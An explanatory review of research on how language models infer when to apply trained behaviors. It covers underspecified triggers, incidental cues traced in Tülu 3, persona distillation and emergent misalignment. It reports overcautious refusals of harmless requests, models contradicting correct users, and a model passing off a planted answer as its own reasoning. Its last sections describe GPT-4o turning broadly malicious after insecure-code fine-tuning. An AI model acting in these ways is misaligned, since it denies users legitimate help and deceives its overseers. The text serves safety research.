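# How language models infer when to apply a behavior from training that never states its trigger

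## What training examples show and what they leave out

A large language model begins as a program that continues text. Its developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, much of which consists of examples of the answers they want. To make a model refuse harmful requests, for instance, they train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. These examples usually don't include the rule itself, such as "refuse when an answer would help someone do harm, and otherwise help". Yet after training the model refuses some new requests and answers others, so it has learned some condition for refusing, which may not be the one its developers intended. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) describe a small Llama model that they had trained on refusals, which refused to explain how to blow up a balloon as well as how to blow up a house.

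Warnings, admissions of ignorance and personas raise the same difficulty. For instance, a training example can end with a medical caveat without showing which other questions call for one.

A *behavior* is something a model learns to do in its answers, such as refusing, adding a warning or writing in a persona's style. The *intended trigger* is the condition under which the developers want the behavior to appear. The *learned trigger* is the condition under which the trained model shows it. This term describes what the model does, without assuming that it holds a rule internally. The *boundary* separates inputs that should bring out the behavior from inputs that should not, and a trained model's own boundary may differ from the intended one. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *Chunky Post-Training* that post-training data "rarely specifies the full boundary of when" a behavior should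 occur.

### How post-training works

Most of what follows involves *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In *supervised fine-tuning* each example is a prompt x with a target answer y. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the target becomes more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

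loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the next target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. A model that reproduces every target with certainty has a loss of zero. The formula has no term for why the target is a good answer.

*Reinforcement learning* doesn't use a target. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is usually another model that developers have trained on human preferences, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For tasks such as mathematics, a program can check the answer instead. A grader may work from a long written policy, but the model receives only a score. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticizes earlier safety training because developers used their written specifications to produce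 labels but never gave the model the specifications, so that models "must infer desired behavior indirectly from large sets of labeled examples".

A *system prompt* is the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message, for example "You are a cheerful cooking assistant". *Hidden states* are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes a prompt. Researchers can compare hidden states to find out which prompts the model represents similarly, regardless of how similar they look to a person. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden states of harmless requests with those of wording from refused requests.

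### Four rules that fit the same examples

Suppose that requests differ only in whether the person intends harm and whether the wording is alarming. Kim and Kim draw much the same distinction, between a prompt's meaning and its surface wording. In this example, every harmful request in the training set uses alarming words and is refused, and every harmless request uses calm words and gets a helpful answer. Four rules would produce all of these answers. The model could refuse when the person intends harm, when the wording is alarming, only when both are true, or when either is true.

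| Request | In training? | "Harm" | "Wording" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming: "How do I blow up a house?" | Yes, refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Harmless, calm: "How do I bake bread?" | Yes, help | help | help | help | help |
| Harmful, calm: "How do I go on collecting my late aunt's pension?" | No | refuse | help | help | refuse |
| Harmless, alarming: "How do I blow up a balloon?" | No | help | refuse | help | refuse |

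The developers presumably want the model to learn "harm". A model that learns "wording" instead will fit every training example, but it will refuse the balloon question and assist with the pension fraud.

A third feature might be whether the request opens with "Can you help me", a phrase that Xue and colleagues identify as one that refusal can attach to. Three yes-or-no features make eight combinations. If the training set still contains only the two extremes, six combinations are unseen. A rule can give either answer on each of those six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the training set. With four features, 16,384 rules fit. Real prompts have far more than four features, though most of the rules in such a count are too contrived for any model to learn.

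These rules all have the same training loss, because the loss is a sum over the training examples and the rules agree on all of them. Testing on held-out examples does not help either if developers draw them from the same source, since the same combinations will be missing.

Machine learning researchers call this situation *underspecification*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the word for any training procedure that could produce many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data. They repeatedly trained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language tasks and health records, changing only details such as the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines things like a network's starting weights. The resulting copies scored similarly on ordinary tests but differed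 on stress tests, which probe inputs that matter in use.

They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which relying on the wrong feature improves the model's score on the training data. One image classifier for skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the best possible score on that data required using them, and every retrained copy would be expected to have the same fault. Refusal training could go wrong in either way. If alarming wording helps predict the right answer in the training set even after accounting for intent, more data of the same sort will strengthen the model's reliance on wording. If wording and intent coincide, something other than the data determines which one the model relies on.

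When several rules fit its training data, a learner tends to prefer some over others, a tendency called *inductive bias*. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias with an experiment very similar to the table above. The experiment fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every positive sentence had both a grammatical property (its main verb ended in "-ing") and a surface property ("the" came somewhere before "a"), while negative sentences had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two. Across 20 tasks of this kind, models that had read little text before fine-tuning mostly followed the surface property, even though they could learn the grammatical one well enough when nothing competed with it. The public version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion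 words, fairly regularly favored the grammatical property.

Identical fine-tuning examples therefore produced different learned rules, depending on what the model had learned earlier. That is mildly encouraging for present models, which have been trained on far more text, but sorting short artificial sentences is very different from judging intent. A model's preference for grammar over word order is no evidence that it will respond to harm rather than to alarming words.

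### Three kinds of training data

Developers can also shrink the set of rules that fit, by changing what the examples cover.

The least informative arrangement is the behavior alone. If the training set holds nothing but refusals, it fills one row of the table, and eight rules fit the two features, "always refuse" among them. Xue and colleagues write the general case as a weighted loss,

total loss = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on ordinary answers),

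and setting α to 1 leaves only the refusals. They then tested a Llama 3 model on harmless rewrites of the harmful training requests, such as a question about getting documents out of an office filing cabinet legally. Before this training the model refused under 4 percent of them. Afterwards it refused all of them.

Developers mix examples of the behavior with unrelated ordinary data. Kim and Kim combine 256 safety examples with 1,024 general instructions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which training data containing about 5 percent refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. The share can be smaller in larger datasets. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a post-training recipe from the open model OLMo, which has 2.1 million supervised examples. About half a percent of them (10,957) come from a safety collection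 called CoCoNot, while hundreds of thousands are everyday chats and mathematics problems.

A mixture like this discourages the model from always refusing, since that would get all the ordinary examples wrong. It does much less to show whether the model should refuse harmful requests or alarming-sounding ones. Algebra problems are both harmless and calmly worded, so ten thousand of them help the model choose no more than one does. Ordinary data will happen to include a few requests that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process, and these may matter more than their number suggests. When Warstadt and colleagues replaced between 0.1 and 1 percent of their ambiguous training examples with ones that distinguished the two rules they were testing, the model with the most pretraining needed few or none of them to adopt the grammatical one. Models with less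 pretraining needed more.

*Contrast pairs* are designed to rule out possible triggers, which ordinary data do by accident. A contrast pair is two prompts that are alike except that only one meets the intended trigger, such as the house and balloon prompts. Pairing the house with a refusal and the balloon with a helpful answer rules out "wording" and "either", but not "harm" or "both". Under "harm", the model should refuse the pension fraud request, while under "both" it should help. A model trained only on prompts with alarming wording could therefore still learn to help with harmful requests in calm words. Ruling out "both" requires an example of such a request being refused.

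Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produce pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share a sentence frame. They start from 2,500 harmful English requests, replace the words that carry the harm with slots, and fill the slots in one way to make a harmful request and in another to make a harmless one. With translation into 44 languages, this yields more than a million prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) serves the same purpose without strict pairs. It takes harmless requests that resemble attacks because they use role-play or a hypothetical framing, samples four answers to each from the model itself, and keeps one that is not a refusal as the target.

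The labels on the harmless half of contrast pairs are less reliable than those on the harmful half. Human experts who checked a sample for Neuwinger and colleagues agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "benign" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful to them. Doubtful labels matter more here than they would on an algebra problem, because contrast pairs are meant to mark the boundary between harmful and benign.

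### How the trigger goes missing

Gaps in coverage would matter less if the examples stated their own condition somewhere. Usually they don't, and the reason varies with the behavior.

For refusals, the developers know which requests they consider harmful, because they sorted them. That judgment determines what goes into the training set, but the examples don't state it. Many refusals include an explanation, as most do in the safety dataset that Kim and Kim used. A typical explanation is that counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties. This explains one refusal, but it doesn't settle how to handle a shopkeeper's question about spotting forged notes, which also mentions counterfeiting. The balloon refusal also came with an explanation, about information that could cause harm. In that case, at least, the model had learned to give reasons that didn't determine when it refused.

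When a model is trained to admit ignorance, the trigger is its own lack of knowledge, which the text of a training example doesn't show. Whether "I don't know" is the right answer to a question about a minor composer depends on what that particular model absorbed in its earlier training. Developers therefore have to test the model before they can write the examples. *R-Tuning* (2023) puts each question to the model and sorts it by whether the answer was correct, so the same question can be sorted differently for two models. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) test each factual claim in a training answer separately. They write five probing questions per claim, sample two replies to each from the model, and count the claim as known if at least two questions bring out replies that support it and no more than two bring out replies that contradict it. This gives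 only an estimate of the model's knowledge, which they call "latent", and the finished training example doesn't record any of the probing.

Personas lose their trigger through a technique that removes it on purpose. In *prompt distillation*, also called context distillation, a developer writes a system prompt, lets a model answer under it, and trains a model to give such answers without it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) expresses the aim as a loss,

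L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where p₀(X | C) is the original model's distribution over texts X with the prompt C in front, p_θ(X) is the distribution of the model in training with no prompt, and D_KL measures how far the second is from the first. The loss reaches zero when the new model behaves without the prompt exactly as the old one did with it. The original purpose was thrift, since a long prompt takes up space and computation every time. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) still uses the method in this way, for medical and safety prompts.

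Persona training can leave the character description out of the student model's prompt to change its *default persona*, the assistant character it shows when no system prompt asks for another. In *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model gets a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease" for a humorous persona, and answers prompts in character. The student answers the same prompts without the list, and training favors the teacher's answers over the student's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) has the student write the answers and trains it to match the probabilities from a frozen copy of the same model that has the character description in its system prompt. The goal is for the student to act as though the description were always there.

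Deleting the prompt loses nothing if the developers want the trait everywhere, but if the prompt had conditions, the student no longer sees them stated. Suppose a system prompt asks for jokes except when the user is upset. The teacher's answers will mostly follow the exception, but after the deletion the student can learn it only from a pattern across examples, and there is hardly any pattern if few of the training prompts come from upset users. Dhoot and colleagues tried some descriptions that phrased traits as procedures for particular situations, opening with words like "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". The student trained on decisions under uncertainty without ever seeing that clause.

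Removing a prompt from the training examples doesn't always remove the condition it stated. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI generates answers with a safety specification in the system prompt, then removes the prompt. The training examples keep the model's written reasoning, which cites the specification, so they still include the reason a request called for a refusal.

Training examples more often leave the trigger unstated, and research offers three explanations of how models then infer it. More than one can be true of the same model. The first is that a model learns *incidental cues*, features of the training prompts such as wording or format that accompany the behavior without being the reason for it, and shows the behavior wherever those cues appear. The second is that training changes a character that the model carries from one context to another, so the behavior appears in contexts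 that have little in common with the training prompts. The third is that a model infers a reason that would account for the examples and extends the behavior to whatever that reason covers. This would explain how *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) could get two different sets of values from one set of cheese preferences by varying the documents a model was trained on beforehand.

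## First view: models learn incidental cues in the training data

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each with its own purpose, such as teaching a model to write code or to correct users who are wrong. Each dataset also has incidental cues. Its prompts may share a verb or a question format, often because one team or one program wrote them all. These cues help a model in training predict which behavior comes next. Murray and colleagues call this *chunky post-training*. The data comes in chunks, and the model responds to signs of which chunk a prompt resembles.

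When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave the same sum as the right answer. Haiku can evidently add, but something about the prompt brought out a habit of contradicting the user. In another case, a parent told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked a child in a room. Opus mistook the message for an amusing riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. Correcting people and solving riddles are both useful in other contexts.

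Nobody has identified the exact cue in the arithmetic case. Murray and colleagues asked Haiku about one sum in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", and never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They saw no clear pattern in the grammar or formatting, but the test shows that the answer depends on wording that doesn't affect whether the sum is right.

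### How this differs from shortcut learning

*Shortcut learning* is the older name for a model's reliance on incidental cues. In the classic cases, the right feature is obvious. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a clear example with 4,038 restaurant reviews. Every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative one does, so a model trained on them predicts a positive rating whenever a review mentions ambiance. But a review that praises the food without mentioning the ambiance is still positive, and a test set of 4,279 counterexamples can measure how often the model gets such reviews wrong.

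Most behaviors in post-training can't be checked against a correct answer. Whether to reply to a vague message with code, or to a frightened one with analysis, is a matter of judgment. Murray and colleagues think this makes chunky post-training a separate kind of failure. The difference looks more like one of degree, because rejecting a correct sum is wrong by any standard and fits the classic definition well, while adding unneeded code is wrong only by a standard that someone must first write down.

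### Searching for misplaced behavior

Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), that needs no access to a model's weights or training data. The tester writes a *rubric*, which describes a behavior and when it is out of place. SURF also needs a stock of *attributes*, short descriptions of prompts such as "The query is in Russian", which a language model extracted from the prompts in an open training dataset. The search then goes in rounds:

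1. SURF draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. Another model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how badly it breaks the rubric. Scores above 70 are for failures that a user would clearly find unwarranted. Under a rubric about wrongly contradicting the user, one answer scored 91 for dismissing a question about a Chinese veterans' law as a "fabricated jailbreak attempt".
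4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far, along with their scores and attributes, in a *replay buffer*.
5. It gives every attribute a weight and draws the next round's attributes in proportion to the weights.

The weight of an attribute a is the sum of the scores of the buffered prompts that carry it:

w(a) = Σ sⱼ, over all prompts j in the buffer that have attribute a

Suppose the buffer holds three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 40. If the first two ask for a yes-or-no answer and only the third is about history, the weights are 170 and 40, and SURF will draw the yes-or-no attribute about four times as often. An attribute that happened to appear alongside the real cue also gains weight, so the weights guide the search but don't establish a cause. Each search typically runs for up to 20 rounds and tends to settle on a different kind of prompt, so Murray and colleagues usually ran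 15 searches in parallel.

They applied five rubrics to six commercial models and to Tülu 3, an open model. In the table, "analytic" means focusing on a task and ignoring the user's distress or other needs, and "rebut" means contradicting a user who is right. Each figure is the percentage of 75 prompts from the search whose answers broke the rubric.

| Misplaced behavior | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
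|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Rebut | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Analytic | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Math | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

SURF selects prompts because they cause failures, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. A figure of 100 means the search could fill its whole output with failures. A zero could mean that the model has no such fault or that the search missed it. The commercial models also date from late 2025. Still, Opus 4.5 scored 1 percent for needless refusals, while smaller models from the same company scored 100 percent, so misplaced refusals this easy to find don't seem to be an inevitable result of how developers assemble data.

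The failures did not depend on one exact phrasing either. Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. For every rubric except the mathematics one, the models still failed in tens of percent of cases. Failures became much rarer when the researchers gave the Claude models Anthropic's published system prompts, so people who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps would presumably see fewer.

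### Tracing a behavior to its dataset

Finding the source of a cue requires the training data, which the commercial developers don't publish. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data it used to post-train Meta's Llama 3.1 into Tülu 3. The supervised part has about 940,000 prompts. Murray and colleagues wrote a second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), to search that part.

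TURF first has a language model write ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every training answer. It converts each attribute into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups prompt attributes with similar embeddings into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.

TURF can also look for the trigger of a particular failure. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model replies at length with code. One judge lists ten features of the answer without seeing the rubric, because judges that know the rubric tend to give useless descriptions like "didn't follow instructions". A second judge, which sees the rubric, picks the three features most responsible for the failure. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar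 features of training answers and counts which features appear in the prompts for those answers. In the mergesort example, 847 of the 1,000 came from answers to prompts that mention a programming concept, 312 from answers to prompts that mention Python and 3 from answers to prompts in Korean. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count.

TURF doesn't adjust this count for how common a feature is overall, so a feature that most prompts share would score high for any behavior. A high count therefore suggests a possible cause but doesn't establish it. Some of these possible causes are convincing, though. SURF had found that Tülu 3 writes unrequested code when a prompt uses elaborate language, and TURF's count for "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" was 831. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of those uses are in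 a single coding dataset.

A model can learn an incidental cue from few examples. Only 220 prompts teach Tülu 3 who made it. The developers wanted the answer "Ai2" for questions about Tülu 3, but the model sometimes gives it for questions about other developers' models too. TURF's count was 212, which is low compared with 831 but close to the maximum possible from 220 prompts. Similarly, in a few training examples the assistant refuses to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 refuses a range of harmless questions about that phone.

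Such cues can distort test scores. NuminaMath, one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, makes up 6.8 percent of the supervised data. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23 percent of NuminaMath's prompts but in only 0.07 percent of those in the other mathematics sets. SymPy, a Python package for algebra, is used in 65 percent of NuminaMath's answers. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it invents the program's output. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from a different dataset without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50 percent, and its accuracy fell because the invented output was often wrong.

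Another part of the data trains the model to extract facts from a passage. Its prompts use phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:", and they ask for only a yes or no. The researchers reformatted 1,500 logical reasoning questions to look like these prompts, but didn't ask for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14 percent. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed little in length or accuracy, so the new layout had not simply made the questions harder.

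Larger models also follow incidental cues. Tülu 3 comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same supervised data. The smallest model followed the cues most consistently, but all three followed them to a significant degree. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) independently found that models associate sentence patterns, meaning common sequences of parts of speech, with subject areas, and that these patterns can sometimes override a prompt's meaning. It found signs of this in GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and a small open model.

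### Changing the data to change the trigger

Adding LaTeX to a prompt tests whether the cue affects the answer, but not whether a particular dataset taught the model to follow it. To test that, Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data, starting with a harmless behavior. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", as do more than 100,000 training examples. Models whose supervised training data didn't contain the phrase never used it. When only some of the examples contained it, models used it more often as that share increased, so a learned trigger can change the probability of a behavior without switching it fully on or off.

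Their main test is about Tülu 3 rejecting true facts. CoCoNot, the safety collection also used in the OLMo recipe described earlier, contributes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the target answer denies the claim. The rules "deny the claim if it is false" and "deny the claim whenever a question has this form" fit these examples equally well, and Tülu 3 learned something close to the second. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he didn't invent it.

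They then varied how many training examples showed a false invention claim being rejected and how many showed a true one being accepted. Removing rejections made the models deny fewer true claims, and so did adding acceptances. The models still rejected over 90 percent of false claims in all cases, so the correction kept the behavior that the developers wanted. Like the harmless half of a contrast pair, the added true claims rule out the question's form as the trigger.

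In a further comparison, they left the rest of CoCoNot out of the training mix. This also lowered the rate at which models rejected true claims, which means that a general tendency to contradict, learned from other prompts, had added to the effect of the 250 examples. Inspecting each dataset separately would miss this kind of interaction.

The learned trigger was also narrower than the question's form alone. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 denied fewer true claims when other exchanges came before the invention question than when the question stood alone, even when those exchanges were examples of rejecting a claim. They attribute this to training, where the model saw this form of question at the start of a conversation and learned to respond to it there. All their searches and attributions use single prompts, so the results may overstate how often these cues matter later in a conversation.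 Longer conversations could also have cues of their own.

A model can learn to use an unrelated word as a cue for reasoning. In the data for Olmo-3-7B's mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay", and the model reasons well when its answer begins with that word. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout this data and retrained the model on it. Retraining raised the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, with "Chicken" supplied as the first word of the answer, from 2.4 to 37.2 percent, about the same as with "Okay". The retrained model still used "chicken" for the bird or the food in other contexts.

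Wang and colleagues' second edit tested a phrase in the prompt, which is closer to a trigger than the opening words of an answer are. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then rose from 6 to 17 percent, compared with 15 percent for "Think step by step". A phrase can evidently act as an instruction to reason even if it doesn't describe reasoning.

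Giving a cue a new meaning worked better than deleting it from the data. After the researchers removed every "okay" from the mid-training data, supplying the word still made the model reason, probably because it had learned the link earlier. Pairing "Okay" with short questions broke the link. The model then responded to the word by writing a new question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2 percent. This result favors adding counterexamples over relying on deletion when a developer finds an unwanted cue.

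### What later training does to a cue

Murray and colleagues trace failures only to supervised data, although Tülu 3 went through two more stages of training. The first was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The second was reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Some learned cues grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally did not disappear. The SymPy habit survived reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though wrong answers might have been expected to discourage it. The researchers found no way to predict which cues would grow stronger.

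Later training also had mixed effects on how other open models responded to cues. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) finds that OLMo 3 adopted answers planted in the question most often after supervised fine-tuning, less often after DPO, and less often still after reinforcement learning. However, after DPO the model more often presented the planted answer as its own reasoning. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a cue that preference training created. After DPO, OLMo 2 began to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, although it had refused the same prompts before. Removing or relabeling the preference pairs responsible made this much rarer.

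Preference data can carry unintended signals for the same reason that supervised data can. People or models compare whole answers, so training partly reinforces every feature that tends to appear in the preferred ones. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) looked for such features in Dolci, an open preference dataset, and found that training on it left a model easier to talk into harmful answers than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. In Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging*, predictions made before training accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how much DPO strengthened or weakened different behaviors (R² = 0.9). Such predictions partly provide the forecast that Murray and colleagues couldn't make.

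For reinforcement learning, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how a trait changes when the reward doesn't mention it. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, such as 1 if the answer follows a user's hint and 0 if not, and let T be the average of s over the model's answers. Let ω be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The new average is E[ωs], where E is the average under the old model. Because the new probabilities must still add up to one, E[ω] = 1, and so

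ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]·E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

The trait becomes more common if answers with it tend to gain probability, for whatever reason. This is a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

Soubki and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, and the model was rewarded only for answering correctly. They varied how often the suggestion was right across runs, then tested the models on wrong suggestions. When suggestions had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on the model's answers. At 50 percent, one run in three produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion, and at 75 and 90 percent, two in three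 did. A model trained without suggestions reached 99 percent accuracy, so it was able to learn the arithmetic.

Runs with the same setting differed only in chance details, yet some learned to calculate and others to follow the hint. D'Amour and colleagues saw the same kind of divergence between retrained copies of image classifiers. The formula matched the measured changes to within 0.016 on average by the end of training. It explains each step after the fact but does not predict whether a new run will learn to calculate or to follow the hint.

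### Where cues explain less

A model can show a behavior without the cue that marked it in training, even when that cue was perfectly reliable. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt switched on. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI applied a reward for this style only when that prompt was present, and the reward turned out to favor metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. That gap is consistent with the model using the prompt as a cue, although the prompt's own request for playful language explains some of it. But as mentions grew under the Nerdy prompt in training, they grew by nearly the same proportion without it. That should not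 happen if models simply tie behaviors to whatever feature marked them in training. Some of the resulting text then ended up in the supervised data for later models, which would have spread the habit further.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, by Rosser and Lee, poses a more general challenge. They chose seven behaviors of OLMo 3, partly using SURF, including bold formatting, arguing both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the mid-trained model on about 25,000 examples, scored each example for its likely contribution to each behavior, removed the top 10 or 25 percent and trained again. For most of the behaviors, this filtering was no more effective than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples pair "valid" with words like "feeling", yet removing the top 10 percent did not make the model say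 "your feelings are valid" any less often. Even deleting every bold marker from the training text did not change the share of answers with bold type. The exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce.

Their scoring methods can work. In a test where half the data was known to cause bad behavior, using a language model to judge and filter the data cut misaligned answers from 18.7 percent to zero. But the negative results come from a model trained with a low-cost imitation of OLMo 3's fine-tuning. That model gave usable answers in the role of an assistant only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published model.

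The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Rosser and Lee measured how much of a behavior a model shows, while Murray and colleagues changed when a model shows it. Tülu 3 probably didn't need the 250 invention questions to learn how to contradict people. The questions taught it to do so in a new situation, which was specific enough that a change in the data could stop it from contradicting people there.

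Incidental cues explain another of Rosser and Lee's results less well. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, most of the seven behaviors still appeared, including arguing both sides and leaning liberal on political questions. Coding problems contain hardly any prompts about politics that the model could have linked to such a habit. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned assistant characters during mid-training, each with a set of habits, and that almost any chat-style examples will bring one out.

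## Second view: models change a shared character, and the condition is lost

If chat-style examples bring out a character that a model already has, as Rosser and Lee suspect, fine-tuning might also change that character. The change would show up wherever the model uses the character, so the behavior would no longer depend on the condition that held throughout the training data.

### Emergent misalignment

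Much of this research began with a result released in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. On new coding tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to harmless questions unrelated to code, including illegal advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. Broad bad behavior that appears after training on one narrow kind is called *emergent misalignment*.

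Every training prompt asked for code, so the examples fit both the rule "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and the rule "do harm in general". The model learned something much closer to the general rule.

Betley and colleagues think emergent misalignment depends on the intent the assistant seems to have in the training examples, not just on the flawed code. When the user asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, training on the same answers did not make the model broadly misaligned. Emergent misalignment is also more than a loss of earlier safety training, because models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, and models trained on unrequested insecure code usually still refused such requests.

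The model partly kept the training condition. Its answers were misaligned more often when the questions asked for a reply as a Python string. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model with an "evil" system prompt, which they left out of the training data. The resulting model was most misaligned when a question had the same structure as the training prompts.

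### Why a narrow rule is harder to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) needed a model that had learned the narrow rule so they could find out why models prefer the general one. Such a model was difficult to produce. In an early round of experiments, they trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned, even with bad medical advice making up only a sixth of the data. Diluting the bad advice about twelvefold removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

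A *KL penalty* did work. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the D_KL of the prompt distillation loss, a measure of how far apart two models' probabilities are. Suppose the original model gives a sound answer with probability 0.99 and a harmful one with probability 0.01, while the model in training gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.6) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.4) ≈ 0.46.

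The researchers trained the model to minimize

total loss = (loss on bad medical advice) + λ × (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty supplies the part of the condition that the examples leave out, which is that the model should behave as before outside medicine. A model trained this way gave bad advice on up to 65 percent of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones.

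Some models trained with a weaker penalty showed no general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights. Those models had learned the general rule, but too weakly for it to show.

With both kinds of model available, the researchers compared them on two properties. *Efficiency* is how low a loss a solution reaches for a given size of weight change. They multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data each time. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change. *Stability* is how well a solution survives disturbance. To measure it they replaced each learned change x with

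x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets its share. At every noise level tested, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution. The narrow solution also didn't last when they removed the penalty and went on training, because the model drifted back to general misalignment.

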